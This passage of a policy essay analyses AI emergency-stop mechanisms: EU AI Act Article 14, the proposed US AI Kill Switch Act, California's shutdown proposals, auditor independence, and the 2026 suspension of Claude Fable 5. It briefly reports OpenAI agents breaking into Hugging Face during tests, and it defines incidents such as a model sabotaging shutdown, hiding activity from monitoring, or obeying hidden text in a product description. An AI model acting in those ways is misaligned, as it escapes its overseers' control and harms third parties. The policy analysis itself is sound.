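Governments know the least about any one system and usually act last. But only a government can force an unwilling company to stop, and it can act on behalf of people who never chose to use the system. Hugging Face, for example, had no way to switch off the OpenAI agents that broke into it because it didn't operate them.

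### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone can then run a copy on their own computers. The developer can withdraw the download or publish a corrected version, but it can't halt or update the copies people already have. To halt those copies, a government would have to find every operator, or the cloud companies that rent them computers, and many of these may be abroad.

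If the wholesaler runs such a model in its own server room, the wholesaler has the only emergency stop. This protects it from a developer's mistake or a government order to the developer, but nobody else can help if the stop fails.

### The European stop button

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to have a stop mechanism. The company that puts such a system on the market must design it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

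The Act's main high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Omnibus, postponed them shortly before then. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, 2 August 2028. A system that buys office supplies isn't high-risk under the Act, so the wholesaler would have no duty under Article 14 even after those dates.

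### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would go further and let a government department order a stop. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. It covers an AI system only if the computing power used to train it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The wholesaler is far below these thresholds, but the developer of its model might be above them.

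The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from answering requests, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would also have to consider requiring milder measures, matched to the severity and urgency of the risk:

- slowing the model down or giving it less computing power
- disabling one of its capabilities
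- suspending it
- moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version

The last of these would suit the wholesaler, since an earlier version of the model could probably go on ordering paper.

The department could issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident". These incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. They also include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down or hiding what it is doing from monitoring, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. This last definition is so wide that it arguably covers an agent that obeys hidden text in a supplier's product description, and few people would want a federal order in that case.

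An order would work like this:

1. The secretary of homeland security consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, then orders action in proportion to the incident.
2. The company acts as soon as practicable, preserves the model's weights and records, warns users where it can, and confirms that it has complied.
3. The department verifies this through an audit, data from the system, an inspection on site or other forensic work.
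4. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order stays in force. The department has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.
5. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order, within 60 days.

The US government would depend on the company to carry out an emergency order. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials would have no shutdown button of their own and no direct access to a developer's servers. To make companies comply, the Act would set fines of up to $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company that earns $500 million a year from its model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so even the smaller fine could exceed its daily revenue. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could afford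 to defy an order for some time.

The department has to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but the bill doesn't repeat this duty for emergency orders, which only have to be proportionate to the incident. An order could meet that test and still disrupt critical infrastructure if a serious incident involves a model that hospitals rely on.

The bill is poorly suited to openly released models. It covers companies that offer a system through a programming interface, a hosted service or "other similar mechanism", and it is doubtful whether publishing a file of model weights counts. The department must consider how companies release their weights when it updates its definitions, but no definition can give a developer control over copies on other people's computers.

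The bill may also miss the kind of incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, while the Hugging Face break-in began during a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released. A lawyer could argue that the test ended once the agents left their controlled environment, but Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

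On 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January.

### Leaving the switch with the developer

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a simpler law in September. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, but the developer would decide when to use it. According to the Turkish news site Anews, he asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected, and a single objection is enough to prevent this. Paul feared that an open-ended mandate would reach AI throughout the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected this as a further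 delay.

Thresholds like those in the House bill would answer Paul's question about small medical programs, but a prescription checker built on a large model would still stop working if somebody switched off that model.

Kennedy's bill would also have done little about a developer that has an emergency stop and decides not to use it. OpenAI could have ended its cybersecurity tests in June and July, but its staff let them continue or restarted them.

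*Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that senators of both parties expected no progress. Mark Warner, a Democrat, told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

### California's proposals

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely and promptly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2026 he returned to the idea with an executive order that gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The order didn't require companies to install anything, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). One of the four experts was Gillian Hadfield, who in 2018 had compared instructions for AI systems to incomplete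 contracts.

The resulting report recommends requiring developers of large systems to demonstrate, not just claim, that they can shut their models down. It also recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger, and lift the order once it has passed. The developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction, but the order would apply in the meantime. After every order, the state's emergency office would investigate what happened and update its safety guidance.

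Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the power is meant for cases in which a developer can't or won't contain its own system. Governor Newsom's staff had drafted legislation by late November, and he wanted lawmakers, who were due back on 7 December, to pass it before he left office. If they don't pass it by then, the legislation will fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

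### What the law requires of audits and spending

California has passed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Newsom ordered state agencies to put both into effect faster.

The November report proposes licences that the state can revoke. It also asks the state to consider assigning an auditor to each evaluation, so that AI companies no longer hire their own. This resembles the random assignment of auditors to factories in Gujarat, and the reason is similar. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, telling state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories.

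Federal law could undo some of this. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for third-party audits, incident reports and openness about risks. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would leave stricter state laws in place, but Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that no new text had followed.

At the national level, there is only a voluntary promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". A company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law, though it would be breaking its promise.

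None of these laws and proposals appears to require a hard spending limit for AI agents or random audits of what deployed agents do. Financial trading rules come closest to a mandatory limit, and they apply whether or not the trader uses AI. The lack of a spending rule is understandable, since an operator that sets no limit mostly risks its own money. The lack of random audits is harder to justify, because testing a model before release or reading the company's safety plan doesn't show an auditor how often the company's agents break policy once deployed.

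### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 was the most powerful model that Anthropic offered to the public. It was a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, which Anthropic added because it considered Mythos too good at hacking for general release. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), the order was an export control, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, that required any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, to have a licence to use the models.

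The order even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic then disabled the models for all its customers, presumably because it couldn't quickly tell which of them were foreign nationals.

The government's reason for the order was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that would have given Fable the abilities of Mythos. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) says CNN learned that Amazon had reported the jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that similar ones worked on other public models. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) says the department never explained its order. Without the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the order prevented a serious or a minor danger.

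On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic began restoring access the next day, with Mythos still limited to vetted organisations. Customers had been without Fable for 18 full days.

Nobody seems to have added up what this cost them. If the wholesaler's system had run on Fable with no substitute, its staff would have had to place 18 days' orders by hand. At five minutes an order, that would have taken 1,500 hours and cost $45,000 at $30 an hour. The wholesaler had done nothing wrong and had no part in the talks between Anthropic and the White House.

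An operator can prepare for this by keeping a second model ready, preferably from another developer. It also needs testing, because instructions that work well on one model may produce odd orders on another. The wholesaler could run the second model for a day each month and have the auditor check a sample of its orders.

### Should a government hold a stop at all?

Supporters of the House bill want to close a gap in the law. MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue* reports that American developers had no duty to be able to switch their models off when Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. A company that is losing money or racing a competitor may also wait too long to shut a model down, and the people harmed by the delay may not be its customers. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu,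 Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that customers will trust agents with more important work if developers can reliably stop them.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the opposite case in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law in time to stop a cyberattack, and more likely to misuse it or create unforeseeable problems. He also expects companies to do only what the law requires, when they might otherwise have competed on safety.

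He is probably right about the timing. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had probably caused a break-in that ended a week earlier. The House bill's 15-day reporting deadline would have let it wait until 4 August to tell the government. California's panel would require a report of a critical incident within 48 hours, in this case by 22 July. Both deadlines fall after the attack ended, so no official could have stopped it. A government stop is useful when a danger continues for days because the developer denies it, can't end it or refuses to, and California's proposal is limited to roughly that case.

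The worry about a false baseline is weaker because it depends on companies competing to build better stops without a legal duty. At the end of 2025, some products for autonomous agents had no documented stop. A minimum standard would improve those products if it applied to them, but the House bill covers only the largest companies, which are the most likely to have a stop already.

Both sides can use the Fable case. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law", and presents the bill as the remedy. With a proper procedure, Anthropic would have had a deadline for an answer, and Congress would have received a report on the reasons. But it is hard to see how the department could have issued the order under the bill. A jailbreak reported by another company isn't sabotage, concealment or mass harm, and it counts as a loss of control only on a broad reading of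 that term. The bill also leaves the export law unchanged, so a future administration could still choose to use that law, which has fewer safeguards.

The same case shows how a stop could be abused. In March, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation usually meant for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge paused the designation. Three months later, another federal department cut off the company's best models. The reports don't prove that the first action led to the second, and the two departments had different legal powers and gave different reasons. But if a government can stop a model without publishing its evidence, it can't easily show that it acted for safety and not to punish a critic.

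A partial stop can also be abused, because somebody decides which companies keep access, and those companies gain weeks over competitors that lose it. During the Fable suspension, the White House also asked OpenAI to restrict its next model to approved partners. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Altman's reaction: "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

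Requiring developers to have a working emergency stop is easier to defend than letting officials order its use. The requirement costs a large developer little and gives officials no influence over who may use a model. The power to order a stop needs safeguards against misuse by the officials who hold it.

### Who checks the holder of the switch?

The two-person rule is an old protection that lets an action take effect only if two people agree to it. The EU's AI Act applies a version of this rule to systems that identify people remotely by their face or another bodily feature. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

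Requiring two officials to agree before an emergency stop prevents some needless stops, but it also means more real emergencies are missed. Suppose each official mistakes 10% of false alarms for real emergencies and misses 10% of real emergencies, and their mistakes are independent. Under a two-person rule, they would stop the system in 1% of false alarms and fail to stop it in 19% of real emergencies, compared with 10% each for one official acting alone.

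| Who can order a stop | False alarms that lead to a stop | Real emergencies without a stop |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 10% | 10% |
| Either of two | 19% | 1% |
| Only both together | 1% | 19% |

Since a needless pause costs the wholesaler little, either person should be able to stop its system. Raising the spending limit should take both.

The choice is harder for a model that thousands of businesses depend on, because both kinds of mistake do serious harm. One solution is to let a single official order a short pause that ends unless someone else confirms it. With a 24-hour limit, the Fable order would have expired on the Saturday evening unless a second authority had reviewed the evidence and agreed.

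The figures in the table hold only if the second person is independent. A deputy who signs whatever the secretary signs will repeat the secretary's mistakes. Under the House bill, the secretary of homeland security has to consult two other senior officials but doesn't need their agreement, and all three serve the same president. A judge would be a better second person for anything longer than a brief pause.

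The U.S. House of Representatives bill only partly separates the roles involved in an order. The department gives the order and the company carries it out, but the department also verifies compliance and decides the first appeal. If the company appeals at the end of its 48 hours, a mistaken order could last a week before the department has to answer, and longer if the department rejects the appeal. The bill also sets no end date for an order. California's plan is stronger on both appeals and duration because it includes a duty to lift the order and allows a court to suspend it.

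The wholesaler can divide the controls among its existing staff. The night supervisor may stop the system, the purchasing manager writes the policies, and the finance department sets the spending limit and assigns the auditor. Each use of the stop goes into the log, where the auditor can check for patterns, such as whether a manager halts the system whenever it is about to buy from a supplier he dislikes.

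Emergency stops are also a target for thieves. Someone who steals the password for the wholesaler's stop can halt its purchasing for a day, perhaps to demand a ransom. With a developer's password, the thief can do the same to every customer at once. A developer might therefore let one engineer stop a single agent but require two people, with separate passwords, to switch off a model for everyone.
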